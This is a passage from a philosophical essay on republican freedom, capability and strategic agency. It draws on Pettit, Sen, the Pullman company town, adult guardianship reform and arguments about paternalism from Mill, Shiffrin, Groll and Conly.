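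Power is *arbitrary* when its holder can use it without having to be guided by the interests that the affected person would readily avow. A king whose every decree happens to benefit his subjects still has arbitrary power over them if he is free to ignore those interests. Interference can also occur without domination. In an example from *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017), a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. The friend interferes without dominating him by making him wait as instructed, but making him wait out of a private conviction that drink is bad for him would be domination, however kind the motive. Simpson notes that Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", which makes it clearer that the issue is who controls the power, not whether its use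 is reasonable.

If the powerful party decided what a person's interests are, any well-meaning despot would pass the test. Consent does not solve the problem, because people can consent to having a master, as many wives once did when they married. Pettit instead required that people always be able to contest a decision effectively. On the private estate, a complaints box that the managers may ignore would not meet this requirement, but a tribunal that could reverse their decisions might. The resident would still lose some cases. For government decisions, Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test", under which the losers should have reason to think they were unlucky rather than overruled by a hostile or indifferent will.

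The last clause limits domination to *some of the choices open to the other*. An employer may dominate a worker in the factory but have no power over her at home. Being too ill to travel is a lack of capacity, which is a different problem from having a guard who could stop you. Pettit thinks governments should try to remedy both.

Domination also comes in degrees, depending for example on how difficult or dangerous it would be to interfere. Since complete protection is impossible, Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for how much is enough. People should be able to look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them reason for fear or deference.

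### Adaptation and flattery

In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) defended Sen against Cohen's charge of athleticism by connecting capability with this idea of freedom. He agreed with Sen that a person can be free without doing the choosing herself, as long as her preference is decisive, so that she gets what she prefers because she prefers it. For example, citizens do not direct police patrols, but their preferences still control what happens if the police prevent street crime because citizens want them to, and citizens could make them resume if they stopped.

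Pettit then asked what it takes for a preference to be decisive. Suppose the estate's managers let the resident leave only when they are well disposed towards her:

| | Managers friendly | Managers hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **She wants to stay** | She stays | She stays |
| **She wants to leave** | She leaves | She stays |

If freedom required only getting what one wants, a resident with hostile managers could free herself by learning to like the estate. Berlin had raised this objection about a prisoner who comes to appreciate prison life. Pettit, like Sen, concluded that a free person's preference must determine what happens whatever she prefers, so the resident must be able to leave or stay as she wishes.

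That condition holds in the column for friendly managers, but only while they stay friendly. A resident who wants to leave but faces hostile managers could flatter them, hide her opinions, or train herself not to mind humouring them. If they warmed to her, she could go. Pettit thought it as absurd to say that she had freed herself by flattery as by adapting. So for her to be free, her preference must also decide the outcome whether or not the powerful favour her, and the bottom right cell would have to read "She leaves".

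The two halves of the argument are not quite parallel. A prisoner cannot unlock his cell by learning to love it, but he may get it unlocked by charming the guard, which changes what he can do. Pettit's case is stronger after the door opens, because the guard can lock it again as soon as the charm wears off. Flattery can therefore bring real but insecure options, which leaves open whether freedom requires security.

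### The generous potentate

Pettit imagined an oil-rich potentate who decides on a whim to spend his income on his very poor subjects. He sets up generous food centres, hires excellent foreign teachers, subsidises public helicopters and flies the seriously ill to the world's best hospitals. His subjects flourish. They are free to refuse anything he provides, and he will very probably continue.

In Pettit's terms, the subjects have good *prospects* of functioning, because they are likely to be well fed, educated and healthy. But they lack the *capability*, because all of this depends on a potentate who may stop providing it whenever he likes. In a variation of the case, they can keep or increase their benefits by fawning on him, his family and his favourites. Pettit allowed that fawning is better than starving, but he thought that most people would find the arrangement repellent and that the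 subjects would lose their status as persons under it.

A simpler argument for caring about capability is that nobody should force people to eat or see a doctor. Pettit gave this argument some weight, but expected critics such as the philosopher Richard Arneson to call the right to neglect oneself a luxury if people would be healthier without it. The potentate's subjects already have that right, so the example isolates the problem of depending on another's goodwill.

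If dependence is the problem, a state could solve it by guaranteeing that everyone functions well and letting nobody opt out. Pettit answered that an agency able to stop people opting out could also stop them opting in, so people would have to stay in its favour. That does not seem to follow, because a court can require schools to admit every child, and the officials who enforce attendance need not have any power to turn a child away. People can therefore be independent of officials' favour without being free to refuse, so the two need separate defences.

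Pettit also suggested that, in normal circumstances, it may be wrong to give up any capability for better prospects. Suppose the potentate's hospitals save 10,000 lives a year, and a constitutional government with less money could save only 4,000. His subjects might reasonably prefer the government, but 6,000 more of them would die each year. The potentate example is good evidence that dependence is bad for people, which is a much weaker claim than that no benefit could outweigh it.

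### Sen's three cases

Sen responded to Pettit in his *Reply* (2001) and again in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), where, according to Qizilbash, he treated Pettit's objection to the capability approach as a serious one. He described three versions of a disabled woman's life. In the first, nobody helps her and she cannot leave her house. In the second, volunteers always help her, so she can go out whenever she wants. In the third, she has well-paid servants who have to obey her, so she can also go out whenever she wants.

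Sen thought that the woman with volunteers is free to move around, so the capability approach separates the first case from the other two. On the republican view, as he understood it, she is unfree in the first case and also in the second, where she depends on the volunteers' goodwill. Sen wanted to keep both ideas because each identifies a difference that the other does not. Being able to go out is an enormous improvement on being stuck indoors, and not having to rely on goodwill is a further improvement. He objected that the republican view has a single focus, whereas freedom has several aspects.

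Republicans can describe all three cases, but they also need two ideas to do so, capacity and control. On Pettit's 2024 account, the unhelped woman lacks the capacity to go out, while the woman with volunteers has it but may be subject to their control. This is close to what Sen was asking for.

It is also unclear whether the volunteers dominate her. A volunteer who stays at home withholds help, which is not obviously interference. In *Republicanism*, Pettit emphasised a different danger, that someone who desperately needs particular helpers will put up with petty interference from them and placate them at any cost. Her need gives them a hold over her, even if stopping their help would not count as interference. The strength of that hold depends on her alternatives. A woman with one devoted neighbour has more reason to avoid complaining than one who can call on forty volunteers from several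 charities.

Qizilbash argues that the capability approach can separate the second case from the third without borrowing from republicanism. If relying on volunteers undermines the woman's self-respect, she lacks a valuable capability in the second case that she has in the third, since Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes the social bases of self-respect. This reply works if she finds it humiliating to ask for help, but it is less convincing if her self-respect is unshaken, because she still depends on goodwill just as much.

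Nussbaum was also more accepting of dependence than Pettit. She wrote that some people need a great deal of care all their lives, and that a just society must look after their carers too. But she warned that talk of care can hide how independent many disabled people could be if public spaces were better designed. Some people would not need volunteers or servants if they had ramps and accessible buses.

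Sen set aside the servants' subservience to focus on the woman's freedom. In a less troubling version, she would have a legal right to paid assistants who could resign, and a public authority would have to replace any who did. In *A life of one's own*, De Wispelaere and Casassas (2014) consider republican freedom a promising account of what justice owes disabled citizens.

### Whether a kindly master matters only as a risk

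The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that a master's unused power in itself reduces freedom. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* summarises their view that a person's present freedom depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with her in future. On this view, most slaves are very unfree because most masters interfere, but a slave whose master is reliably kind is considerably freer.

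Carter and Kramer can also account for flattery. If Nora may go out only when she has been charming at breakfast, she cannot both sulk and go out, so she has lost that combination of options. *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (Carter 2008) considers whether republican and liberal definitions lead to equivalent judgements about freedom, either because they ultimately describe the same thing or because domination and interference are distinct but tend to occur together. In a similar dispute about law, Pettit argues that only republicans can explain how democratic laws make people freer. *Freedom and Actual Interference* replies that a law can interfere with people while protecting them from greater interference.

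Kramer's best example is a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but lives as a recluse, foraging and meditating. Kramer says the giant dominates his neighbours without making them any less free.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that republicans neglect probability. They want the probability of non-interference to be as high as possible in each situation, including situations in which the powerful party is hostile, however unlikely those are. The difference is easiest to see if we split the risk into two factors:

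P(interference) = P(the other party wants to interfere) × P(they succeed, if they want to).

Suppose a kindly master has a 1% chance of wanting to interfere with his slave this year, and nothing would stop him. The risk of interference is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. A spiteful neighbour has a 50% chance of wanting to interfere with his target, but the law would let him succeed only 2% of the time, so the risk is 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01. If only the overall probability matters, the slave and the neighbour's target are equally free in this respect. Republicans care particularly about the chance that an attempt to interfere would succeed, which is 50 times as high for the slave. Flattery can make the master less likely to want to interfere, but it doesn't reduce his power to do so.

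Carter and Kramer could accept part of this. Moods usually change faster than legal systems, so the master's 1% is probably less reliable than the neighbour's, and anyone who cares about future interference should take that into account. But even if both figures were certain to stay the same, something would still seem wrong with the slave's position. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the problem is his subordinate status, not a lack of freedom, and Simpson agrees. That seems to describe the gentle giant case better, where the neighbours have nothing to fear and owe the giant no deference. It is less convincing for Nora, since her husband also has power over what she does with her day.

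### Whether other people could always join forces

Simpson argues that nobody could ever have republican freedom. He imagines three masters, any two of whom could overpower a slave together, though none could do it alone. If the first master wants to interfere and the other two refuse out of kindness to join in, the slave is plainly at the mercy of those two. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated if all three are kind, because it remains sensible for him to ingratiate himself with them, and only their goodwill protects him.

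Everyone who lives among other people depends on their goodwill in much the same way. In parts of rural India, Simpson writes, upper-caste villagers have within living memory lynched Dalits, people at the bottom of the caste system, for taking water from a communal well. Suppose the villagers sincerely give up the caste system, and a young Dalit man now fetches water without thinking of danger. He could fight off any one of them but not a group. On Pettit's theory he is still unfree, because only the villagers' convictions have changed, and the goodwill of those with power is not enough to make anyone free.

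Pettit can't easily deny that unorganised people have power together, because his theory relies on that power to keep the state in check. The state protects people from each other, and the people must in turn be able to resist the state, if necessary by revolution, which no citizen can carry out alone. If citizens have the power to resist before they organise, then a group of neighbours also has the power to attack someone before it organises. If unorganised citizens lack this power, nothing stops the state from dominating everyone.

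Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might one day act together cannot always do so now. They describe a woman who jogs through a park each evening, past the homes of many people, any two of whom could overpower her. Even if two of them want to, they cannot attack together unless each knows what the other wants and both know of a plan, such as where to meet. In a healthy society, even raising the subject would be risky. By contrast, the white customers of a café in the American South in the early 20th century might all know that if one of them told a Black customer to leave, the others would help force him out, in which case they dominate him even if no one tells him to leave.

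Citizens can meet these conditions for resisting a government if, for instance, they remember past protests, belong to civic groups, and expect others to support them. That does not enable them to attack a random individual, and Lovett and Pettit think the same norms would make such an attack harder to organise.

This is a good answer to the charge of impossibility, but two difficulties remain. First, Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave with three kind masters may have reason to fear them even if they cannot yet act together. They attribute his fear to the probability that the masters will become able to do so, which is the sort of explanation Carter and Kramer give for the slave with one master. Second, the norms that protect the jogger exist only because enough people are disposed to uphold them. Simpson concludes that freedom always relies partly on other people's civic virtue. Pettit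 comes close to agreeing in his 2024 essay, where he accepts that law cannot contain some forms of domination, such as those that work through gossip or bullying.

### Non-domination and strategic agency

Like strategic agency, freedom from domination concerns power, so it is closer to strategic agency than welfare is. But a person can have strategic agency without much freedom from domination, or the reverse.

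Suppose a court gives the resident of the estate an unconditional right to her home, meals and medical care, and a tribunal hears her complaints about everything else. She no longer has to please the managers to be treated well. But she has kidney failure, and the estate has the only dialysis machine within 500 miles. She wants to play in an orchestra, but the only work nearby is in forestry. No one is stopping her from joining an orchestra, and no one has the power to. By Pettit's definition she lacks a capacity but is not dominated, though he would expect the state to help if it could, perhaps by paying for a second machine in a city. Until it does, she has little power over where she lives or what she does there.

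Less extreme differences are common. Pettit accepts that people can be equally free persons, each able to look the others in the eye, even if only some can afford a private plane or speak to the public through the mass media. Someone with secure rights, a modest income and few skills may have the same status as a rich surgeon but far fewer ways to change her life.

The courtier Thomas Cromwell is the reverse case. A tradesman's son, he became Henry VIII's chief minister, grew rich, helped to rewrite the laws he lived under, and married his son to the queen's sister. In 1540 the king turned against him, and he was beheaded without a trial. For years he had shaped the main terms of his own life as few of his contemporaries could, but he was at the king's mercy throughout.

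Since strategic agency has to last long enough for a person to carry out plans and revise them, the king's power reduced Cromwell's strategic agency. A minor official with a legally protected post would have been more secure but would have had much less to decide. Strategic agency comes in degrees, and Cromwell had a great deal of it, but only while the king favoured him. This dependence also limits a courtier while he is still in favour, because he has to spend some of his effort pleasing the king and drop any plan the king would hate.

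## Being safe and cared for without strategic agency

Cromwell had a great deal of power over his life and very little security. A person can also be in the opposite position, safe and well looked after but with hardly any power over how she lives. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Other people can supply most of what makes a person's life go well.
2. Nominal freedom requires only a formal right to choose among the options on offer.
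3. Strategic agency requires that a person's own decisions can change the main terms of her life, including which options she will have later.
4. Someone can supply the goods in premise 1 and respect the right in premise 2 without letting her decisions change those terms.
5. So a person can live well and have nominal freedom without strategic agency.

Premises 2 and 3 follow from the definitions, so a critic has to reject premise 1 or premise 4. Premise 1 includes the word "most" because some theories treat achievement or self-direction as part of welfare, and nobody can supply those for someone else. A theory refutes the premise only if it implies that nothing, not even a cure for pneumonia, is good for people who lack control.

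### The eight combinations

If we treat welfare, autonomy and strategic agency as simply present or absent, there are eight combinations. Some theories rule out some of them.

| Welfare | Autonomy | Strategic agency | Example | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A healthy doctor with savings who could change her job or move to another town | No theory discussed here |
| Yes | Yes | No | The resident of the estate | Oshana's account of autonomy |
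| Yes | No | Yes | A contented landowner who owes his convictions to a hypnotist | Sumner's theory of welfare |
| Yes | No | No | The resident after the managers have filtered her letters | Sumner's theory of welfare |
| No | Yes | Yes | A rich widower who can live as he likes but is overwhelmed by grief | No theory discussed here |
| No | Yes | No | A hungry political prisoner who keeps his convictions | Oshana's account of autonomy |
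| No | No | Yes | A powerful official with implanted values and a painful illness | No theory discussed here |
| No | No | No | An indoctrinated member of a sect that starves him and stops him leaving | No theory discussed here |

Oshana's account and Sumner's theory each allow for welfare without strategic agency, but combining them rules it out. If autonomy requires power over one's life, and happiness counts towards welfare only when it is autonomous, then a competent adult without that power has no welfare. The resident of the private estate would then be no better off happy than miserable, which is a good reason not to combine them.

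### Pullman, Illinois

The town of Pullman is a real case that satisfies Premise 4. George Pullman's railway-carriage company built it for its workers in the early 1880s, about ten miles from Chicago. In *Pullman* (1885), the economist Richard Ely described clean, handsome streets and brick houses, where even the cheapest flats had water and gas. He estimated that rents were about three-fifths of Chicago's. Men injured at work usually received full pay while they recovered. About 7 in every 1,000 residents died each year, compared with about 15 in the rest of the surrounding township, although Pullman's residents were probably younger because many were newly arrived workers.

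The company owned every building and all the land. It could end any lease on ten days' notice without giving a reason, and it employed three-quarters of the town's workers. When some of the men tried to set up a mutual insurance fund against accidents, the managers discouraged it. Residents had some formal rights, including the right to leave and to elect the school trustees, but all except one of the school board's members were officers of a Pullman company. Ely concluded that for the citizen of Pullman "everything is done for him, nothing by him".

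A depression began in 1893, and orders for new carriages collapsed. The United States Strike Commission's *The Pullman Strike* put the average wage cut at about 25% between September 1893 and May 1894. The company did not lower its rents. The commission found them 20 to 25% higher than rents for similar housing in Chicago and nearby towns, leaving aside beauty and sanitation. This conflicts less with Ely's estimate than it seems to, because he was writing ten years earlier and took the quality of the houses into account. But tenants who could no longer afford that quality could not rent a plainer house from the company for less.

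In *The Strike at Pullman*, company president Pullman and second vice-president Wickes told the commission that the average wage cut was 19% and that the company had accepted contracts at a total loss of about $52,000 to keep men at work. On their figures, in April 1893 a skilled workman on average pay had to work 3.8 days to cover the average monthly rent of $10. A year later, he had to work 4.9 days. Many men also had fewer hours. A minister had publicised the case of a workman who earned $9.07 in half a month and owed $9 of it in rent. Wickes confirmed both figures but objected that the man had worked only about 44 hours, not the 120 the minister claimed.

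Another part of the federal report, *Pullman's Palace Car Company*, records that dividends rose from $2.52 million to $2.88 million in the year to July 1894, while total wages fell from $7.22 million to $4.47 million. These figures suggest that the company could have afforded to lower the rents. They do not show that building carriages was profitable, because the company earned most of its income from running sleeping cars.

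In May 1894 a committee of workers asked the company to restore their wages. According to the Newberry Library's *In the Shops*, managers refused to negotiate and dismissed three committee members the next day, and 3,000 workers then walked out. The company said it had laid the three men off in the ordinary course of business. The company also rejected repeated requests for arbitration. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Strike Commission*, Pullman said that whether to keep operating at a loss was something "the company should decide for itself". The shops reopened in August, and people seeking work there had to leave their union, according to an extract in the Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890*.

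Pullman and Wickes insisted that "no paternalism has ever been in the plan", and they were partly right, because the company expected a 6% return on the houses and hoped they would attract good workmen. But it also kept saloons out of the town, at least partly for the workers' own good. Tenants had as little say over the rents, which were set for profit, as over the rules made for their benefit.

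In its good years, the town combined decent living conditions with little power for its residents. Ely exaggerated in saying that every resident was completely at the company's mercy. Only about a third of the shop workers rented from the company, and so many people moved away that one woman who had lived there for two years knew just three families who had arrived before her. The workers also kept the shops closed for almost three months by striking together. They had some strategic agency, but much less in a depression, when other jobs were scarce.

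### Adult guardianship

Under guardianship, a court appoints someone to make decisions for an adult it considers unable to make them. Ireland's version, wardship, was based on an 1871 law. The High Court controlled a ward's money and could decide where she lived and what medical treatment she received, according to its view of her best interests. A "committee", usually a relative, managed her daily affairs under the court's supervision.

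*The journey from wardship to supported decision-making* (National Disability Authority, 2026) draws on meetings with 27 current and former wards. Eleven of them could not contribute, so researchers interviewed their committees instead. Several relatives said that the court's backing had helped them obtain wheelchairs, adapted cars and home help. But many wards disliked having to ask permission to travel or spend their own money. One woman complained that she had no chance to learn from bad decisions as other people her age did. "You're meant to make wrong decisions," she said. A former ward, however, said the court's control had stopped him from spending a large payment too quickly.

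Article 12 of the United Nations *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity includes the power to make decisions that the law recognises, such as signing a contract. States must also give disabled people access to any support they need to use this capacity. The UN's *General Comment No. 1 on Equal Recognition Before the Law* interprets the article to mean that a disability must never be a reason for denying someone legal capacity, and that states must abolish all practices that violate the article.

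The main alternative to guardianship is supported decision-making, in which people a disabled person trusts help her understand her options, but she makes the decision. This seems clearly better for someone who can choose a home once a friend has explained the tenancy agreement. It is harder to apply to someone in a coma. *Support for decision-making guidance in England*, a review of 40 guidance documents, finds that most treat support as a way to help someone become able to decide. A newer approach, closer to the convention, also provides support when another person has to make the decision. Under this approach, a doctor might still decide for the patient in a coma, but would try to find out what she would have wanted.

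Ireland began replacing wardship in April 2023. The National Disability Authority reports that 250 people had left it by the end of November 2025 and 1,602 adults remained. Of those who left, 78% received a decision-making representative, so someone else still decides for them, but now according to their will and preferences. In five of the hearings that researchers observed, the person could have made decisions jointly with a co-decision-maker, but nobody suitable was willing, so the court appointed a representative to decide for them.

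There is less evidence on whether supported decision-making improves people's lives. The Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Supported Decision Making in Minnesota* (2025) evaluates five organisations that provided direct services to 567 people over 15 months. They helped 71 people to find a less restrictive arrangement, regain some rights or end a guardianship. The evaluation had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have done so anyway. Friedman's *The Quality-of-Life Benefits of Assisted Decision-Making* analyses about 6,000 interviews with disabled people and reports that assisted decision-making has advantages over full guardianship. But its category of assisted decision-making includes limited guardianship, and courts do not assign people to full guardianship at random.

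These studies show more clearly that some people under guardianship can make more of their own decisions than the law allowed. They do not show that all of these people need less help. Someone may need a carer every day and still be able to decide where she lives. De Wispelaere and Casassas argue that justice requires both enough support for a decent life and equal social status for those who receive it.

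### She may leave

The estate's resident can lack strategic agency even though nobody forces her to stay, because the value of a right to leave depends on what she would lose by leaving. In Pullman, the company said it never required its workers to live in its houses. The Strike Commission found this "not entirely tenable", because workers believed that the company favoured its tenants when work was short. Moving to a cheaper house could therefore put a man's job at risk.

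Workers who wanted to leave altogether needed savings. According to Pullman and Wickes, 2,425 employees had accounts at the town's savings bank in July 1893. Their deposits averaged about $240, or nearly five months' average pay. A skilled man with that much saved could afford to look for work elsewhere, at least in normal times. An unskilled labourer earning $1.30 a day, who by Ely's account could barely live after paying his rent, had the same right to leave but was much less able to use it.

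A more comfortable life on the estate should not count as an exit cost. Suppose we rate the resident's life there at 80 out of 100 and the life she could have elsewhere at 60. If the managers improve the food and raise the first rating to 90, she has more to lose by leaving, but she is no less able to live elsewhere. If they pay her in vouchers that only the estate's shop accepts, and the second rating drops to 20, they have reduced her power. We should therefore judge exit costs by how well she could live outside, not by the gap between the two lives.

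Some obstacles to leaving grow with time. After twenty years on the estate, the resident may have lost touch with her friends outside, and her trade may be out of date. Similarly, former wards in Ireland said they welcomed their freedom but were nervous about making decisions after years without practice.

The objection succeeds when people can realistically leave and have good alternatives. A diner does not need a vote on a restaurant's menu if there are twenty other restaurants on the street. Similarly, a resident with savings, an in-demand trade and friends in several towns would have considerable strategic agency, even without a say in the estate's rules.

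### She does not mind

The resident may be happy for the managers to decide where she lives. She may have adapted to her situation, like the contented slave, or she may simply find such decisions tedious. If she has considered the matter and doesn't care, her lack of power may do her no harm. But she still lacks power, just as a man without a passport can't cross a border even if he never wants to travel.

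Outsiders should also be careful about assuming that people do not mind. During his ten days in Pullman, Ely could not find one resident willing to criticise the town publicly, and many residents believed the company had spies. He got franker answers by taking his wife's boots to different shoemakers to have buttons sewn on, and chatting to them while they worked. A visitor who only asked people whether they were satisfied might have concluded that nearly everyone was.

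The resident may sincerely not mind lacking control now but come to mind later. She might fall in love with someone in another town or develop an allergy to the estate's pine trees, and she would then need the power she had never missed. Whether lacking it matters before then depends on what control is worth to someone who is doing well.

### She agreed to it

If the resident read the estate's rules, compared them with her other options and signed a contract, she made at least one important decision about her life. Agreeing to let others decide does not always mean losing strategic agency, since everyone delegates some decisions, and a person who had to make them all herself would have little time for anything else. *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* distinguishes guardianship from a power of attorney, which a person gives voluntarily to someone she has chosen.

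Delegation preserves strategic agency to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- The person understands what she is handing over, and to whom.
- It covers only certain decisions or a certain period.
- She, or someone independent acting for her, can review how the other party uses it.
- She can end it at a cost she can afford.
- She remains competent enough to take the decisions back.

The first condition makes the delegation her own decision, and the others protect her power to revise it. Irish wardship often failed to meet the first. One woman told researchers she had not understood what was happening when she became a ward. A relative said the family learned only afterwards that the ward could not marry or travel freely. The resident's contract meets the first condition, but it meets none of the others if it covers her home and work for life and does not let her withdraw.

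A patient who trusts a surgeon to remove her gall bladder cannot withdraw her consent under anaesthetic, and the removal is permanent. The delegation still preserves her strategic agency because it is limited to one operation and ends when she wakes up. Reversibility in this sense applies to the arrangement, not to everything done under it. She needs to be able to understand the risks, get a second opinion and refuse further treatment, but she doesn't need to know how to operate. If the surgeon also removed an ovary without her agreement when there was no emergency, he would have gone beyond what she delegated.

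Self-binding contracts are a harder case, because they are meant to stop a person from changing her mind at certain times. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder agrees, while she is well, that a hospital may treat her during a manic episode even if she refuses. The agreement would be useless if she could cancel it during the episode. But she can cancel it whenever she is well, so it helps her carry out her long-term plans, just as giving a friend the key to his drinks cabinet helps a man drink less. The main danger is that the hospital might call any refusal a symptom. An independent doctor should therefore decide whether she is having an episode, and the agreement should expire unless she renews it.

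A contract that could never be cancelled would be different. John Stuart Mill argued that someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of his liberty, and so defeats the purpose of letting him make such choices.

A monk who vows obedience for life gives up much more control than the patient does, since his abbot can decide what work he does and whether he moves to another house. The vow can still be well informed, because Catholic orders usually require a trial year and then several years of temporary vows before a monk commits for life. The abbot's power also has limits, because he must follow the order's rule, and in many monasteries the monks elect him. The Church can also release a monk from his vows.

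How much strategic agency the monk keeps depends largely on what would happen if he left. At thirty, with a degree and a family who would take him in, he could start again fairly easily, but at sixty, under the same vow, with no savings and no recent work outside the monastery, he might find it almost impossible. An order could preserve more of his strategic agency by paying a pension to monks who leave and letting them practise a trade while they stay. He might not want these protections, since for some people a vow is valuable partly because it is hard to go back on. In that case he has used his strategic agency to give much of it up, and that may have been a wise choice.

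## What control is worth when welfare is secure

A monk who vows obedience gives up control for a life he values more. The estate resident's life is already going well, so the question in her case is what she would gain from more control. Suppose the managers could guarantee that her welfare will never fall. She might still want control for three reasons: it protects her interests, it makes her life more her own achievement, and it respects her as the person entitled to decide about her own affairs.

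The guarantee has to leave out control. If control is part of welfare, as some objective-list theorists think, nobody could guarantee the resident's welfare without giving her control, and the case could not test what control adds. So suppose the guarantee covers only goods that other people can supply, such as health, comfort, company and interesting things to do.

### Protection against mistakes and changes

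In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave two reasons for thinking adults usually look after their own interests best. A person cares more about her own well-being than almost anyone else does, and she knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances. Officials must rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit her case. Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal matters was that the public would probably interfere wrongly, and in the wrong place.

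Mill allowed some exceptions. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. Mill also excluded children and, notoriously, whole societies that he considered backward, which shows how easily people in power can decide that other people's judgement does not count.

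Mill's claim about knowledge is weaker where expertise matters, since a surgeon knows more than the resident about her gall bladder. But control can protect her even from people who usually know better. Suppose the managers make 100 decisions about her life and get 95 right, whereas she would have got only 80 right by herself. If she can overrule them, she might reverse four of their five mistakes and, wrongly, two of their good decisions. The number of right decisions is then

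95 − 2 + 4 = 97.

If she wrongly reversed more than four good decisions, the power to overrule would leave her worse off.

Control also protects her if the managers change. The workers of Pullman lived fairly well until a depression began, and then found they had no say over their rents. Even a small risk adds up over time. If there is a 2% chance each year that a new owner or a bad harvest will ruin the arrangement, the chance that it lasts forty years is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

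A perfect guarantee would remove these risks, and with them this reason for wanting control. But in practice managers can only make promises. If the resident can enforce a promise in court, she already has some control; otherwise she has to hope that they will keep it. The protective argument therefore applies to nearly every real case. It does not show that she must hold the power herself, because an independent inspector might catch more of the managers' mistakes than she would.

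### A life as one's own achievement

Mill admitted that someone might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm without ever using his own judgement. But he asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. He thought that judgement, like a muscle, grows stronger only with use, and that it matters what kind of people we are as well as what we do.

Suppose the resident writes a novel. The managers want her to succeed, so they secretly pay a publisher to print whatever she sends and hire readers to praise it. She is as happy as any successful novelist and, unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine, she has written a real novel, but she did not earn its success. A guarantee of success therefore takes away something many people want, which is to succeed by their own efforts. If the managers only guarantee her against ruin, by promising meals and medical care however bad the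 novel is, she can still fail as a novelist, and any success will be her own.

She could write the novel without any say in the estate's rules, so this argument supports control over her projects more directly than it supports strategic agency. Strategic agency would give her a larger part in deciding which projects her life contains. If the managers assigned her to writing when she wanted to be a nurse, the book might still be a real achievement, but she would have had little to do with the decision to spend ten years on it. This is a matter of degree, since someone can deserve a lot of credit for a happy marriage that her parents arranged.

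Something can be good without being an achievement, as Cohen's example of living without malaria shows, and people differ in how much they care about achievement. The argument gives the managers a reason to let the resident attempt things that matter to her, and sometimes fail, but no reason to put her in charge of the water supply.

### Respect for a person's judgement

In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that paternalism is wrong because its motive is insulting, even when the act makes the person's life better. She defines a paternalist as someone who substitutes his own judgement or action for another person's, in a matter that is legitimately hers to decide, because he considers his own superior. By this definition, a refusal to help can also be paternalistic. If the resident asks a neighbour to help her put up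 shelves, and he refuses only because he thinks she should learn to do it herself, he has substituted his judgement about her affairs for hers.

Because Shiffrin focuses on motives, she also holds that some acts that look paternalistic are not. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts, and they may seem to be protecting people from bad bargains. Shiffrin replies that a court may instead be unwilling to help one person exploit another, which implies no judgment about the weaker party's competence.

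Daniel Groll adds a distinction in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012). Suppose the resident wants to keep her upstairs rooms. The managers estimate that climbing the stairs lowers her welfare by 5 points a year and that the distress of being moved against her wishes would lower it by 8, so they let her stay. She gets what she wants because she wants it, yet the managers have treated her wish as only one factor in calculating what is good for her. If they later estimated that the stairs lowered her welfare by 10 points, they would move her.

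In Groll's terms, the managers treat her will as *substantively* decisive, meaning that it happens to outweigh the other considerations. He thinks a competent adult's will about her own good should be *structurally* decisive, meaning that once she has decided, concern for her good no longer counts as a reason to overrule her. Weighing someone's wishes against her other interests is appropriate when she can't decide for herself, as with a patient who has advanced dementia and becomes upset when nurses thwart her. If the managers do the same with the resident, they treat her as if she were incompetent, even if she always gets her way.

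A guarantee of welfare does not answer this complaint. The managers may be right about the stairs and everything else, but she can still object that the decision was hers to make. Her objection is about who has the authority to decide, so she does not need to be the better judge.

The respect argument does not apply to every decision the managers make for the resident, however. Managers who move her to make room for guests need not doubt her judgement, so she needs a different objection to them, such as Pettit's complaint about domination. The argument also does not settle which matters are hers to decide. Smoking in her own garden may be one of them, but smoking in a shared dining room is not. If she has asked the managers to choose her doctor and can withdraw that permission, they do not insult her by choosing one.

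### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that governments should sometimes force people to do what is good for them. She relies on psychological research showing that people make predictable mistakes even by their own standards, such as underestimating their own risks or giving too much weight to the present. A smoker who wants to see her grandchildren grow up but smokes twenty cigarettes a day is serving her own interests badly. Conly thinks that giving people information often fails to help. She also objects to nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, because they can be manipulative and still leave many people to make the mistake. She thinks an open ban on cigarettes would be more honest and work better.

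Conly sets four conditions for such a law. It must promote the long-term ends people actually have, rather than ends officials think they should have. It must be effective. Its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, including the distress people feel at losing a choice. And it must be the most efficient way to prevent the harm.

In reply to the charge of disrespect, she says that everyone, including legislators, makes these mistakes, so the law does not single anyone out as inferior. She also thinks it is not respectful to treat people as more rational than they are.

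One problem is that people's ends differ. Suppose that out of 100 smokers, 80 would be grateful for a ban after a year and 20 have considered the risks and would still rather smoke. The ban serves the ends of the 80 and defeats those of the 20. Conly can say that the benefits outweigh this loss, but she can't tell the 20 that the ban helps them get what they want. On Groll's view, their decision should have settled the matter as far as their own good is concerned. Conly treats it as evidence about their good, which other evidence can outweigh. Facts about smoking wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

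Mill's worry about bad interference also applies to legislators, who have biases and, in some cases, depend on donations from industry. Conly answers that legislators can take their time and consult experts, and that they aren't craving a cigarette when they vote. This is a good answer for cigarettes, where the evidence is overwhelming and nearly everyone wants to avoid lung cancer. It would be much less convincing for a law about whom to marry or what work to do, because people want different things and outsiders know less about what would suit a particular person.

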